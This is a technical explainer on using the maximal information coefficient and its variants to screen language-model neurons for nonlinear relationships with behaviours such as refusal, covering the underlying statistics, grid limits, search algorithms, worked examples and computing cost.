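# Screening neurons for nonlinear links to model behaviour with the maximal information coefficient

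## What a neuron screen is and the statistics it uses

The maximal information coefficient (MIC) is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly two variables depend on each other, whatever the shape of the dependence. David Reshef, Yakir Reshef and colleagues (2011) introduced it in *Detecting Novel Associations in Large Data Sets* for data sets with hundreds of variables, where nobody can look at every pair or know in advance what kind of relationship to look for. They proposed scoring every pair, ranking the pairs and examining the top of the list, and they tried this on data about global health, gene expression, baseball and gut bacteria.

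A neural network poses much the same problem. A large language model contains hundreds of thousands of small computing units called neurons, and a researcher may want to know which of them are related to a particular behaviour, such as refusing a request. The researcher can record every neuron on a set of prompts and follow the 2011 recipe. MIC is appealing here because the relationship need not follow a straight line. Whether it works depends partly on the number of prompts, because MIC is the highest of many candidate scores, and the highest of many scores tends to be high by chance. It also depends on whether the neurons MIC ranks highest really have the strongest relationships with the behaviour.

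### Neurons, activations and behaviour variables

Current language models are mostly transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector of numbers, the hidden state, for each token. It updates these vectors layer by layer. Every layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on one token at a time. The neurons are the units in the middle of the MLP. In the plain design that Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, write out, neuron $c$ takes the hidden state $h$ and outputs

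$$m_c = \phi(w_c \cdot h + b_c),$$

where the weights $w_c$ and $b_c$ come from training and $\phi$ is a fixed nonlinear function. That single number is the neuron's activation. The MLP multiplies it by a vector that belongs to the neuron and adds the result to the hidden state, so the activation sets how much of that vector goes in. A negative activation puts in its opposite.

Newer models such as Llama-3.1-8B, Meta's open model with 8 billion parameters, use a gated design that multiplies two factors, $\phi(w_{\text{gate}} \cdot h) \times (w_{\text{up}} \cdot h)$, so anyone running a screen must choose which number to record. Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Pruning*, record the product. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) normally uses the first factor alone. With the usual choice of $\phi$,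 that factor never falls below about −0.28, whereas the product can take large positive or negative values. Some of the older scores that the paper tests are much less effective on the product, so anyone who reports a screen should say which number they recorded.

A behaviour variable records what the model did on an input, such as whether it refused, how long its answer was, or how much probability it gave to some word. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the difference between the model's raw scores for a singular and a plural verb, such as "is" and "are", after an unfinished sentence. Some screens instead use a property of the text, such as its language, with the same statistics. One neuron and one behaviour variable, measured on the same $n$ inputs, form a pair, which a researcher can draw as a scatter plot of $n$ points.

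Siam and colleagues ran a complete screen to find the neurons that matter most to models specialised in mathematics or programming. For the mathematics models, they fed in 800 school maths problems, 800 reading-comprehension questions and 800 everyday conversations, and reduced each neuron to one number per prompt. A neuron's score was its mean on the maths prompts minus its mean on the others, divided by its standard deviation over all prompts. As a follow-up, they deleted neurons and tested the model again. Deleting the lowest-scoring tenth lowered the larger mathematics model's accuracy from 94.5% to 92.2%. Deleting roughly the highest-scoring tenth made performance collapse completely.

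The follow-up matters because a score shows only that activation and behaviour vary together. A neuron may be active on refused prompts because it helps cause the refusal, or because it responds to the word "explosive" in prompts that the model refuses for other reasons. Changing the neuron and rerunning the model can tell these cases apart.

When the network itself computes the behaviour variable, gradients provide a more direct method. Arora and colleagues use them to estimate how much changing each neuron's activation would change the difference between the two verb scores. A statistical screen needs only the recorded numbers, so it also works for a label that a human judge assigned afterwards, for which no gradient exists.

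### Relationships that a straight line misses

Many screens use Pearson's correlation coefficient $r$, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the points of a scatter plot follow a straight line. Dravid and colleagues use it to match neurons between different models. The score Siam and colleagues use is a rescaled Pearson's $r$. For a yes-or-no variable, $r$ equals the standardised difference in means multiplied by $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the share of "yes" inputs. With 800 maths prompts among 2,400, that factor is 0.47 for every neuron, so ranking by $r$ would give the same list.

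Suppose now that the behaviour variable is how favourable the model's answer is, from −2 to 2, and that one neuron responds to strong opinions of either kind. At the five ratings its activations are 4, 1, 0, 1 and 4. The mean rating is zero, so the top line of the formula for $r$ is just the sum of rating times activation:

$$(-2)(4) + (-1)(1) + (0)(0) + (1)(1) + (2)(4) = 0.$$

The correlation is exactly zero, even though the rating completely determines the activation. A researcher who ranked neurons by the size of $r$ would find this one at the bottom. Spearman's correlation, which replaces the values with their ranks, is also zero because the ranks fall and rise in the same way. In simulations by Reshef and colleagues, a noiseless parabola scored −0.01 on both Pearson and Spearman, and 1.00 on MIC.

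It is unclear how many real neurons look like this, but there is some reason to expect them. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons exert most of their influence when their activation is above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. If both extremes accompany the same behaviour, the scatter plot has a U shape. Siam and colleagues take the absolute value of every activation before averaging, which happens to straighten such a U. But this step can also hide a neuron whose positive activations go with the behaviour and whose negative ones go against it. MIC doesn't need the step, and it's probably better to keep the sign of each activation.

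Earlier screens for language neurons used too crude a statistic. They counted a neuron as "on" whenever its activation was positive, and looked for neurons that were on far more often for some languages than for others. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* instead measures how much the full distributions of activations overlap between languages. To check the result, the experimenters replaced the chosen neurons' activations with their average over the other languages and measured how much worse Llama-3.1-8B predicted text. For English, replacing the neurons picked by the two older scores made no measurable difference, while replacing those picked by the new score raised the negative log-likelihood by 1.47 on Wikipedia text and 1.87 on a second corpus. The older scores missed neurons with a real effect, so those neurons never reached the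 follow-up test. The cause was the on/off score rather than an assumption of linearity, but any screen with an unsuitable statistic risks the same failure.

### Mutual information and the vocabulary of testing

Mutual information is the amount, in bits, that knowing one variable tells about another. For two variables $X$ and $Y$ that each fall into categories, it is

$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{i,j} s_{ij}\,\log_2 \frac{s_{ij}}{a_i\,b_j}.$$

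Here $s_{ij}$ is the share of inputs that fall into category $i$ of the first variable and category $j$ of the second, while $a_i$ and $b_j$ are the overall shares of those two categories. If the variables are independent, $s_{ij}$ equals $a_i b_j$ for every pair of categories, so each logarithm is zero and the sum is zero.

Take 100 prompts, half of which the model refused, and a neuron whose activation was high on half of them:

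| | Refused | Complied |
|---|---|---|
| High activation | 40 | 10 |
| Low activation | 10 | 40 |

If activation and refusal were independent, each cell would contain 25 prompts. Each of the two large cells contributes $0.4 \log_2(0.4/0.25) = 0.271$ bits, and each of the two small ones contributes $0.1 \log_2(0.1/0.25) = -0.132$ bits. The total is 0.278 bits. The maximum is 1 bit, which the neuron would reach if its activation were high on every refused prompt and low on every other prompt.

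Mutual information can detect curved relationships because its formula doesn't depend on the order of the categories. With equal numbers of prompts at each rating, the U-shaped neuron above has 1.52 bits of mutual information with the rating but zero correlation. Activations are continuous, so they must be divided into categories before counting, and MIC tries many grids to do this.

A more familiar measure of strength is R², the share of the variation in one variable that a function of the other explains. At R² = 1 the points lie exactly on a curve, and at R² = 0.8 a fifth of the variation is noise. When statisticians test MIC on artificial data, they calculate R² using the curve from which they generated the points.

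The remaining terms describe how a researcher decides whether a score is due to chance. The p-value is the probability that two unrelated variables would give a score at least as high as the observed one. Power is the probability that a test detects a real relationship. A test with power 0.3 for a weak kind of relationship will find about three in ten of the neurons that have it, and the ranked list won't show that the others were missed.

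A neuron screen tests so many neurons that chance alone can produce thousands of false positives. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 3,072 MLP neurons each, or 36,864 in total, and Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers of 14,336, or 458,752. The language models that Dravid and colleagues studied have from about 40 thousand to 2 million neurons. If no neuron in Llama-3.1-8B were related to the behaviour, about 22,900 would still pass a threshold of p < 0.05. For comparison, the global health data in the 2011 paper had 63,546 pairs of variables, about a seventh of the number that one behaviour variable forms with this model's neurons.

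Two error rates account for the number of tests in a screen. The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false positive among all the tests. The false discovery rate is the expected share of false positives among the pairs the researcher reports, so a list of 200 neurons at a rate of 5% should contain about ten false positives. Each one leads to a wasted follow-up experiment, which many researchers will accept.

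### How many inputs there are, and how many are independent

Recent neuron studies differ enormously in the amount of data they use.

| Study | What the researchers looked for | Inputs | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arora and colleagues | Neurons that control verb agreement | 300 for finding them and 40 for testing, in each of four tasks | Pair of sentences |
| Siam and colleagues | Neurons specific to mathematics or code | 800 per data set | Prompt |
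| *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* | Neurons specific to a language | 100,000 for each of seven languages | Token |
| Dravid and colleagues | Neurons that recur across models | About 10 million, or 50,000 | Token, or image |
| Tigges and colleagues | Text that drives a neuron beyond its observed maximum | 10 billion, as the comparison corpus | Token |

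Much of this spread comes from whether each data point is a token or a whole response. One forward pass through a page of text gives hundreds of activations per neuron, one for each token. But a behaviour such as refusing, lying or getting the answer wrong belongs to a whole response, so it gives only one value per prompt, and often somebody has to grade it. A screen for such behaviour will usually look like the first two rows, with a few hundred inputs or perhaps a few thousand.

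Counting tokens instead of prompts gives a larger $n$, but tokens from the same prompt are not independent. They share a topic, a language and a style, and through attention each token's hidden state depends on the tokens before it. Consider ten prompts of 100 tokens each, five of which the model refused. All 100 tokens of a prompt carry the same label. Suppose a neuron is unrelated to refusal but responds to the topic, so its activation is steady within each prompt and differs between prompts. There are 252 ways to pick five prompts out of ten, and in two of them the refused prompts have either the five highest activations or the five lowest. The neuron therefore has a 1 in 126 chance of separating the refused prompts from the others perfectly. The scatter plot would then show 1,000 perfectly separated points, which chance would practically never produce if the points were independent. If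 every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B behaved this way, about 3,640 of them would show perfect separation by chance.

Real neurons vary within a prompt, so the damage is usually smaller. For a straight-line correlation there is a standard approximation to the number of independent observations that the tokens are worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}} \approx \frac{N}{1 + (m-1)\,\rho_x\,\rho_y}.$$

$N$ is the number of tokens, $m$ is the number per prompt, and $\rho_x$ and $\rho_y$ are the correlations in activation and in behaviour between two tokens of the same prompt. A label such as refusal is the same for every token in a prompt, so $\rho_y = 1$. With $\rho_x = 0.3$, the thousand tokens are then equivalent to about 33 independent observations. If the behaviour varies from token to token regardless of the prompt, $\rho_y$ is near zero and the effective number of observations is close to $N$. Correlation between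 tokens also affects MIC, although the formula doesn't apply to it exactly.

The safe approach is to reduce each neuron's activations to one number per prompt, as Siam and colleagues do by averaging over tokens. However, averaging nearly erases a neuron's strong response to a single word in a long prompt. The maximum over tokens, or the activation at the last token before the answer, would preserve more of that response.

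Whole prompts can also depend on each other. The sentences in the verb-agreement tasks come from templates, and the two sentences in a pair differ in little more than the number of a noun, so 300 pairs provide much less information than 600 independent sentences would. This has little effect on Arora and colleagues' results, because they judge neurons by intervening on held-out pairs rather than by p-values. The dependence would affect a MIC screen on the same sentences more.

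### Whether single neurons are worth screening

For several years, most interpretability researchers would have advised against screening neurons, because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neurons to represent unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore trained sparse autoencoders, second networks that re-express the activations as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time.

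Several results from 2026 support using neurons themselves as the units of analysis. In January, Arora and colleagues measured how many units of Llama 3.1 8B are needed to reproduce the model's choice of verb when every other unit in the comparison is held at its average value. About 200 MLP neurons gave a near-perfect match, which put neurons level with sparse-autoencoder features. Part of the earlier gap between the two came from where the neurons were measured. Using the MLP's output instead of its intermediate activations required about 100 times as many units.

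Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire went further in October with the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which counts a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles". Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of the poles in the model Qwen3-32B have one main job, and that about another 7% have two related jobs. The estimate comes from preliminary audits, and Cammarata presents it as part of a working hypothesis. It also depends on how weak activations are treated and on what counts as one thing, as Cammarata acknowledges. The follow-up paper by Tigges and colleagues gives firmer measurements on a related model, in which switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations at each step raised prediction loss by only 2.9%.

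*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, November 2026), a paper from Anthropic's fellowship programme, examines both what activates a neuron and what the neuron adds to the output. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, but a neuron can still activate for unrelated subjects at different times. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the name John both for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for John the Evangelist. Its contribution is the same each time, but its activation on a mixed set of prompts would not track either subject cleanly.

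Other results are less encouraging. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the switching-off test on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. The share of neurons needed fell with model size in all four families of conventional models, from 37.9% to 21.5% in Google's Gemma 3. But the number needed rose, and the largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest. Dravid and colleagues found that as models grow, the neurons that recur across independently trained models become more selective but make up a smaller fraction of the total.

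A screen can still work despite most of this, because it only needs a neuron's activation to vary with the behaviour, even if the neuron has other functions. The number of neurons involved matters more. If only a few are responsible for a behaviour, each may have a strong relationship with it that a few hundred prompts can reveal, but if thousands are, each relationship may be weak and statistical power becomes the main limit. The second case is plausible, since Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons.

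A trained classifier may predict a behaviour better than a neuron does. In Shone and Dunlap (2026), *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A screen is for finding which parts of the network to examine, so a classifier is probably the better choice for someone who only wants to predict refusals.

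### MIC and its two claimed properties

A brief search of preprints and the web in December 2026 found no published study that used MIC to interpret the neurons of a trained network, though one may well exist. The search did find engineering uses. Wang, Han and colleagues (2020) used MIC to measure how relevant the hidden neurons of a deep belief network, an older kind of layered network, were to its input and output, and grew or pruned the network during training based on the results. *A Soft Sensing Technique Based on Weighted Variational Auto-Encoder* describes a system for industrial plants that scores learned features by a weighted MIC with the quantity it has to predict, and uses the scores to guide training. Both methods were judged by whether they produced a better network, so a score that was high by chance would do little harm as long as predictions improved.

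Two studies with a more similar purpose used other statistics. *Opening the black box of neural nets* (2018) compared the hidden neurons of networks for a particle-physics task with variables physicists had devised for the same task, using mutual information divided by $\sqrt{H(X)H(Y)}$, where $H(X)$ and $H(Y)$ are the entropies of the two variables. *PCACE* (2021) ranks the hidden units of image networks with an algorithm that transforms both variables to maximize their linear correlation. That method would also find the U-shaped neuron. In the comparison by Reshef and colleagues, this maximal correlation and MIC were both 1.00 for a noiseless parabola, but for three noiseless sine waves the maximal correlation was 0.64 to 0.80, while MIC was 1.00.

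MIC is the highest normalised mutual information that any allowed grid on the scatter plot yields. Reshef and colleagues claimed that it has two properties, generality and equitability. Generality means that with enough data the score picks up a wide range of relationships, including some that no single function describes. They proved that as the sample grows, MIC tends to 1 for any noiseless function that is nowhere flat, and to 0 if and only if the variables are independent. A neuron screen will therefore detect the U-shaped neuron given enough prompts, though the proof does not establish how many. Equitability means that equally noisy relationships get similar scores whatever their shape. In their simulations, a straight line and a sine wave, both with an R² of 0.80, received nearly the same MIC. If this held in general, ranking neurons by MIC would put the least noisy relationships first,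 but other statisticians have disputed the equitability claim.

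## How the coefficient is computed

MIC divides the scatter plot into cells using different grids. For each grid, it computes mutual information from the share of points in each cell. The result depends on where the grid lines are. For example, the table of refused prompts was based on an assumed cut-off for high activation, and a different cut-off would have given a different number of bits.

### The definition

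Take a grid $G$ with $k$ columns and $\ell$ rows, and let $I_G$ be the mutual information that its cell counts give. This is the naive estimate, which is too high on average because chance unevenness in the counts looks like information. For each grid size, find the placement of lines with the highest $I_G$, and divide by a number that depends only on the size:

$$M_{k,\ell} = \frac{\max_G I_G}{\log_2 \min(k,\ell)}.$$

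These scores, one for each grid size, make up the characteristic matrix. MIC is the largest entry among the sizes with fewer than $B(n)$ cells:

$$\text{MIC} = \max_{k\ell < B(n)} M_{k,\ell}, \qquad B(n) = n^{0.6}.$$

MIC depends only on the order of the points along each axis, so it doesn't change if we take the logarithm of a neuron's positive activations or rescale them in any other way that preserves their order. Exchanging the two variables doesn't change it either.

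The division puts grids of different sizes on one scale. A point's column can't provide more information about its row than is needed to identify the row, and the same holds with rows and columns swapped. The mutual information of a grid therefore never exceeds $\log_2$ of its number of rows or columns, whichever is smaller. The maximum is 1 bit for a grid with two rows and 3 bits for an eight-by-eight grid. Without the division, a noiseless straight line would score 3 bits on the eight-by-eight grid, while a noiseless wave that fits best into two rows and many columns could never score above 1. With the division, both score 1. This doesn't show whether scores for noisy relationships also become comparable.

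Other divisors would also keep the score between 0 and 1. *Equitability Analysis of the Maximal Information Coefficient, with Comparisons* (Reshef, Reshef and colleagues, 2013) considers dividing by the smaller of the grid's row and column entropies. Entropy is the uncertainty, in bits, about which row (or column) a point falls into. It is given by $H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$, where $p_i$ is the share of points in row (or column) $i$. Suppose all points lie in two boxes on the diagonal of the plot, a share $p$ in the lower-left box and the rest in the upper-right one, with no relationship inside either box. With plenty of data, MIC equals the entropy of this split, which is 1 at $p = 0.5$, 0.47 at $p = 0.1$ and 0.08 at $p = 0.01$. The entropy divisor would give a score of 1 in all three cases, but 0 once the smaller box was empty.

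*Measuring Dependence Powerfully and Equitably* (Reshef, Reshef and colleagues, 2016) proved this observation as a theorem. With the divisor $\log_2 \min(k,\ell)$, a small change in the distribution of the data causes only a small change in the score. This is not true if the divisor is substantially smaller or if the mutual information isn't divided at all.

### The limit on the number of cells

The division does not prevent overfitting. *Equitability, mutual information, and the maximal information coefficient* (Kinney and Atwal, 2013) describes a grid that gives practically any data set, even random numbers, the top score. For an even number of points, no two of which share a value on either axis, the grid has two columns with half the points in each, and a separate row for every point. A point's row then determines its column, so the mutual information is 1 bit, and dividing by $\log_2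 2 = 1$ leaves a score of 1.

That grid has $2n$ cells, but a limit of about $n$ cells would still be much too loose. Take two equal columns and $n/2$ rows with two points in each. If the variables are unrelated, the two points of a row fall in the same column about half the time, which gives roughly 0.5 bits before anyone has moved a line to improve the score. So $B(n)$ has to grow more slowly than $n$. With the default exponent it grows like this:

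| Inputs (n) | Grid limit (n to the power 0.6) | Cells in the largest allowed grid | Average points per cell in that grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 6.7 | 6 | 4.0 |
| 50 | 10.5 | 10 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 15.8 | 15 | 6.7 |
| 250 | 27.5 | 27 | 9.3 |
| 1,000 | 63.1 | 63 | 15.9 |
| 5,000 | 165.7 | 165 | 30.3 |

The last column is only an average. A search that moves the grid lines freely can leave a single point in its own cell.

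The limit also determines which shapes can get a high score. A U shape needs three columns and two rows, or six cells, and the limit for the 24 time points of the yeast gene data in the 2011 paper is just large enough. A sine wave with four full periods needs eight columns and two rows, or 16 cells, which the limit first allows at 102 inputs. Few neurons are likely to rise and fall four times as a behaviour variable increases. For a neuron screen with several hundred prompts, the default allows many more cells than the plausible shapes need, and the extra grids mostly make high scores by chance more likely.

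The exponent 0.6 doesn't follow from any theory. Reshef and colleagues wrote in their 2011 paper that they "usually" set the limit this way, and in 2013 they called it a heuristic suggestion. *A Novel Algorithm for the Precise Calculation of the Maximal Information Coefficient* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2014) explains that the inventors looked for the exponent above which scores for unrelated data stay away from zero as the sample grows and below which they approach zero, and 0.6 met this criterion in simulations. The criterion can't single out 0.6, because the 2016 theorems show that these scores approach zero for every fixed exponent between 0 and 1, although an exponent of 0.9 might need an enormous sample before the scores came down.

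For the rest of the 2013 paper, the inventors switched to $n^{0.55}$ and a coarser search, because this was much faster and did not appear to affect equitability much. With 1,000 inputs, the new exponent lowers the limit from 63 cells to 44. Kinney and Atwal objected that the inventors gave no mathematical rationale for either exponent. The objection is fair, and the inventors more or less conceded it in later work by treating the exponent as a setting to tune. In the 2016 simulations, scores were too high for weak relationships when the exponent was large, and too low for strong relationships when it was small.

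Reshef, Reshef and colleagues (2015) give advice based on such simulations in *An Empirical Study of Leading Measures of Dependence*. To detect whether any relationship exists, they recommend a limit of about 4 cells if the expected relationships are simple and about 12 if they are complex, whatever the sample size. To compare the strength of relationships, they recommend an exponent from 0.5 for large samples to 0.75 for small ones. They also note that the limit can stop growing at some point, since 70 cells were enough for good equitability on their test functions at 5,000 inputs. A researcher should choose the exponent before seeing the scores, because trying several and keeping the most impressive list would add a second maximisation to the one over grids.

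Chen, Zeng and colleagues (2016), in *A New Algorithm to Optimize Maximal Information Coefficient*, replace the fixed limit with a stopping rule. Their method, ChiMIC, adds column boundaries one at a time. After adding each one, it compares the columns on either side with a chi-square test, which checks whether two sets of counts differ by more than chance would explain. If the p-value is above 0.01, the search stops. On a noisy straight line with 1,000 points, the original method used about as many cells as the limit allowed, while ChiMIC stopped at a two-by-four grid. The 0.01 threshold limits the grid size, but the finished score still needs its own test. The threshold isn't a real error rate, because the search picks the most favourable place for each boundary before testing it.

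### The heuristic search

Even with the limit, there are too many grids to try them all. With 1,000 points, there are more than $10^{34}$ ways to draw seven columns and nine rows. The original software therefore uses a heuristic that spaces the lines evenly on one axis and optimises only the other. Twelve points are enough to work through this heuristic by hand. Let the behaviour variable $x$ take the values 1 to 12 and the activation be $y = |x - 6.5|$. The activations fall from 5.5 to 0.5 over the first six points and rise back to 5.5 over the last six, forming another noiseless U. The limit is $12^{0.6} \approx 4.4$, which permits only two-by-two grids.

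The heuristic first draws the rows so that each contains the same number of points, or as close to it as ties allow. Here the boundary is between 2.5 and 3.5, with six points above and six below.

Next it reads the points from left to right and groups neighbours that fall in the same row. The twelve points form three groups: three high, then six low, then three high. A column boundary inside a group never gives higher mutual information than one at the group's edge, so only two of the eleven possible positions remain.

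Noisy data produce many short groups, and checking all of them would take too long. When the number of groups exceeds $c$ times the number of columns sought, the heuristic merges neighbouring groups until about that many remain, each with a similar number of points. The default is $c = 15$, so a search for four columns works with at most about 60 groups. The search can't place a boundary inside a merged group, so it may miss the best one.

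The heuristic then finds the best column boundaries by dynamic programming, a method that solves a large problem by storing the answers to smaller ones. Mutual information equals the entropy of the rows minus the average entropy that remains inside the columns. The rows are already fixed, so the task is to make the remaining entropy as small as possible. Number the groups from left to right. Let $N(s,t)$ be the number of points in groups $s+1$ to $t$, and let $H(s,t)$ be the entropy of their rows. If $D(t,j)$ is the smallest total that the first $t$ groups can reach with $j$ columns, then

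$$D(t,j) = \min_{s<t}\,\bigl[\,D(s,j-1) + N(s,t)\,H(s,t)\,\bigr], \qquad D(t,1) = N(0,t)\,H(0,t).$$

The formula works because, once the last boundary is fixed at $s$, the best arrangement to its left doesn't depend on anything to its right. The program can therefore compute $D$ for one column, use those values to compute it for two columns, and so on. With $m$ groups in all, the best mutual information for $j$ columns is $H(\text{rows}) - D(m,j)/n$.

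In the example, the rows have an entropy of 1 bit. If the boundary goes after the third point, the left column contains only high points, so its entropy is zero. The right column contains three high and six low points, so its entropy is 0.918 bits and it contributes $9 \times 0.918 = 8.26$ to the total. The other possible boundary gives the same total by symmetry. The mutual information is therefore $1 - 8.26/12 = 0.311$ bits, and the normalized value is the same because $\log_2 2 = 1$.

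Finally, the heuristic swaps the axes, repeats the procedure and keeps the higher score for each grid size. In the example, it splits the points into two columns of six and searches for the best row boundary. Every activation occurs once in each half, so no boundary separates the halves and the score is 0. The heuristic reports a MIC of 0.311.

An exhaustive search finds a slightly better grid. Its upper row contains only the activations 4.5 and 5.5, which gives four points against eight, and its column boundary falls after the second point. The left column contains two high points, and the right one contains two high and eight low. The entropy of the rows is 0.918 bits and the average remaining entropy is $\tfrac{10}{12} \times 0.722 = 0.602$ bits. The difference, taken before rounding the two terms, is 0.317 bits. The heuristic can't find this grid because it always spaces at least one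 axis equally, and here both boundaries are off-centre.

Both scores are low, even though the relationship has no noise, because the grid limit rules out a third column. With three columns, the boundaries could go after the third and ninth points, all the points in each column would lie in one row, and the score would be 1. A three-by-two grid has six cells, which the limit first permits at $n = 20$, since $19^{0.6} = 5.9$ and $20^{0.6} = 6.03$. The same noiseless U therefore scores about 0.3 with 19 inputs and 1 with 20.

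### How far the result can fall short

The gap of 0.006 in the example is harmless, but gaps in real data can be much larger. Zhang and colleagues compared the heuristic with an exhaustive search on one million pairs of fruit-fly genes. The two agreed for 2.4% of the pairs. The heuristic's average score was 0.342, against 0.479 for their own search method, which matched the exhaustive search for almost all pairs. For one pair of yeast genes with 23 time points, the heuristic gave a score of 0.307 and the exhaustive search 0.516. For another pair, the scores were 0.285 and 0.423.

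These series were short, and the gap seems to be smaller for larger samples of unrelated data. On 500 random points, Zhang and colleagues' method found 0.151 and the heuristic found 0.148, though this was a single example and their method took over 12 hours. The exhaustive program took four and a half hours for each yeast pair because it tried every combination of lines on both axes. But the limit for 23 points is 6.6 cells, which leaves about 10,600 possible grids. A program that tried only those would finish almost at once, so the exact score is easy to compute for very small samples.

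A more thorough search also raises the scores of unrelated pairs, so a higher score isn't automatically better. A shortfall that differs from pair to pair would harm a neuron screen, because it would change the ranking. There is some evidence that the shortfall does differ. In the 2013 paper, Reshef and colleagues let the search choose two or three rows from 20 narrow ones instead of spacing them equally. With 5,000 points, this reduced the differences between the scores of equally noisy functions of different shapes. They concluded that some of those differences came from the heuristic and not from MIC itself.

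Scores from different programs, or from one program with different settings, are therefore not interchangeable. A table of significance thresholds applies only to scores computed with the same algorithm and the same values of $B(n)$ and $c$, so anyone who reports a screen should state all three.

### MICe and TICe

The 2016 paper by Reshef and colleagues removes the mismatch between the definition and the program by changing the definition. The new statistic, MICe, divides the points equally along the axis with more grid lines and optimises the position of the lines on the other axis. If a grid has two columns and five rows, for example, each row contains a fifth of the points and the search looks for the best column boundary. As before, the mutual information for each grid size is divided by $\log_2 \min(k,\ell)$ and entered in a matrix, and the statistic is the largest entry within the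 grid limit.

The definition of MICe fixes one axis, so only a one-dimensional problem remains, and dynamic programming solves it exactly. The heuristic uses the same dynamic programme to approximate a maximum over all grids, but for MICe the result is the defined quantity itself.

Using more grid lines can make up for the worse positions that equal spacing gives them. In the twelve-point U, with three equal columns of four points, the best row boundary leaves the middle column entirely low and the outer ones entirely high, and the score is 0.918. With four equal columns of three points, a row boundary at the median gives a score of 1. This grid has eight cells, while the freely placed grid had six. Reshef and colleagues proved that with unlimited data and ever finer grids, the two definitions lead to the same number, which they call the population value of MIC.

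In small samples, the score can depend on which axis of a square grid is spaced equally. Neither axis has more lines than the other, and the inventors' two papers break the tie differently. The 2016 definition spaces the columns equally, which gives the twelve points a score of 0 on a two-by-two grid. The 2015 definition spaces the rows equally, which gives 0.311. A screen should therefore put the neuron on the same axis throughout. A very small sample also needs a looser grid limit than $n^{0.6}$ for MICe to detect even a simple curve.

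The exact algorithm for MICe takes a number of steps proportional to $n^2B(n)^2$, which is too slow for regular use. In practice, programs first merge the points on the optimised axis into groups, much as the heuristic does. The number of groups is $c$ times the largest number of bins sought on that axis. The number of steps then grows as $n + B(n)^{5/2}$, compared with $B(n)^4$ for the original heuristic. The resulting statistic is slightly different but has the same guarantees. Reshef and colleagues found in 2015 that $c = 5$ works well in most settings and that even $c = 1$ is only moderately less accurate.

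The main guarantee is consistency: the score approaches the population value as the sample grows. Reshef and colleagues proved this for MICe and for the exact version of the original MIC, provided that $B(n)$ keeps growing but stays below $n$ raised to some power less than 1. The heuristic has no such proof. Like the 2011 proofs, the theorem doesn't give the number of prompts needed, which has to be estimated through simulation. With 500 points and a limit of $n^{0.6}$, MICe had a lower median squared error than the heuristic at every noise level, across 16 types of function. When the inventors averaged the errors instead, the heuristic was better only for the cleanest relationships, with an R² above about 0.9.

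The second new statistic, TICe, adds up the entries of the same matrix instead of taking the largest:

$$\text{TICe} = \sum_{k\ell \le B(n)} [M]_{k,\ell},$$

where $[M]_{k,\ell}$ is the score of the best grid with equal spacing on the axis that has more lines. Its purpose is to test whether there is any relationship at all. A sum uses every entry and depends less on a single score that is high by chance, so the inventors expected it to be a more powerful test. The sum isn't a measure of strength between 0 and 1. With a limit of 9 cells there are six grid sizes, so TICe can be as high as 6, and values are comparable only between pairs with the same limit and the same number of inputs.

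Reshef and colleagues proved that a test based on TICe is also consistent, meaning that with enough data it detects any kind of dependence. The proof again assumes a limit that grows with the sample size. In 2015 they wrote that they suspected this growth is necessary, because a fixed number of equally spaced lines may miss a sufficiently complicated relationship however many points there are. This matters little for neurons whose relationship with the behaviour is a slope or a U.

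The inventors recommend using TICe to discard pairs that show no significant relationship, then MICe to rank the rest. Both come from the same matrix, so computing the second takes little extra computation, even if TICe uses a smaller part of the matrix. Albanese, Riccadonna and colleagues (2018), in *A practical tool for maximal information coefficient analysis*, implemented this procedure in the free program MICtools. By default, it uses a fixed limit of 9 cells for TICe and sets $c$ to 5. For MICe, the exponent depends on the sample size, from 0.85 below 25 inputs to 0.40 above 40,000. With 100 inputs, the exponent is 0.75 and the limit is 31.6 cells, twice the original default. With 5,000 inputs, the exponent is 0.50 and the limit is 70.7 cells, less than half the original default for that sample size. For the twelve-point U, the limit would be 8.3 cells, enough for the grid with four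 equal columns that gives it a score of 1.

Merging points also makes MICe less accurate. In simulations by Albanese and colleagues, MICe tended to be too low for the more complicated relationships, which they attribute to the fast algorithm.

### The cost of screening a whole model

Screening Llama-3.1-8B against one behaviour variable requires computing the coefficient for 458,752 pairs, one per neuron. The 2013 paper gives run-times for the original heuristic at 1,000 inputs, averaged over ten noise levels for each type of relationship. With the default settings, a pair took from 0.55 seconds for a line or an exponential curve to 0.86 seconds for random numbers. With an exponent of 0.55 and $c = 5$, a pair took 0.028 to 0.037 seconds. The 2015 paper adds times for unrelated pairs, with three settings for MICe. The last column gives the time to screen every neuron on a single processor.

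| Statistic and settings, at n = 1,000 | Seconds per pair | One pass over 458,752 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Original heuristic, default settings (2013) | 0.55–0.86 | 70–109 hours |
| Original heuristic, exponent 0.55 and c = 5 (2013) | 0.028–0.037 | 3.6–4.7 hours |
| Original heuristic, default settings (2015) | 0.963 | 123 hours |
| MICe, set for the best equitability (2015) | 0.199 | 25 hours |
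| MICe, set for speed with 80% of the best equitability (2015) | 0.0172 | 2.2 hours |
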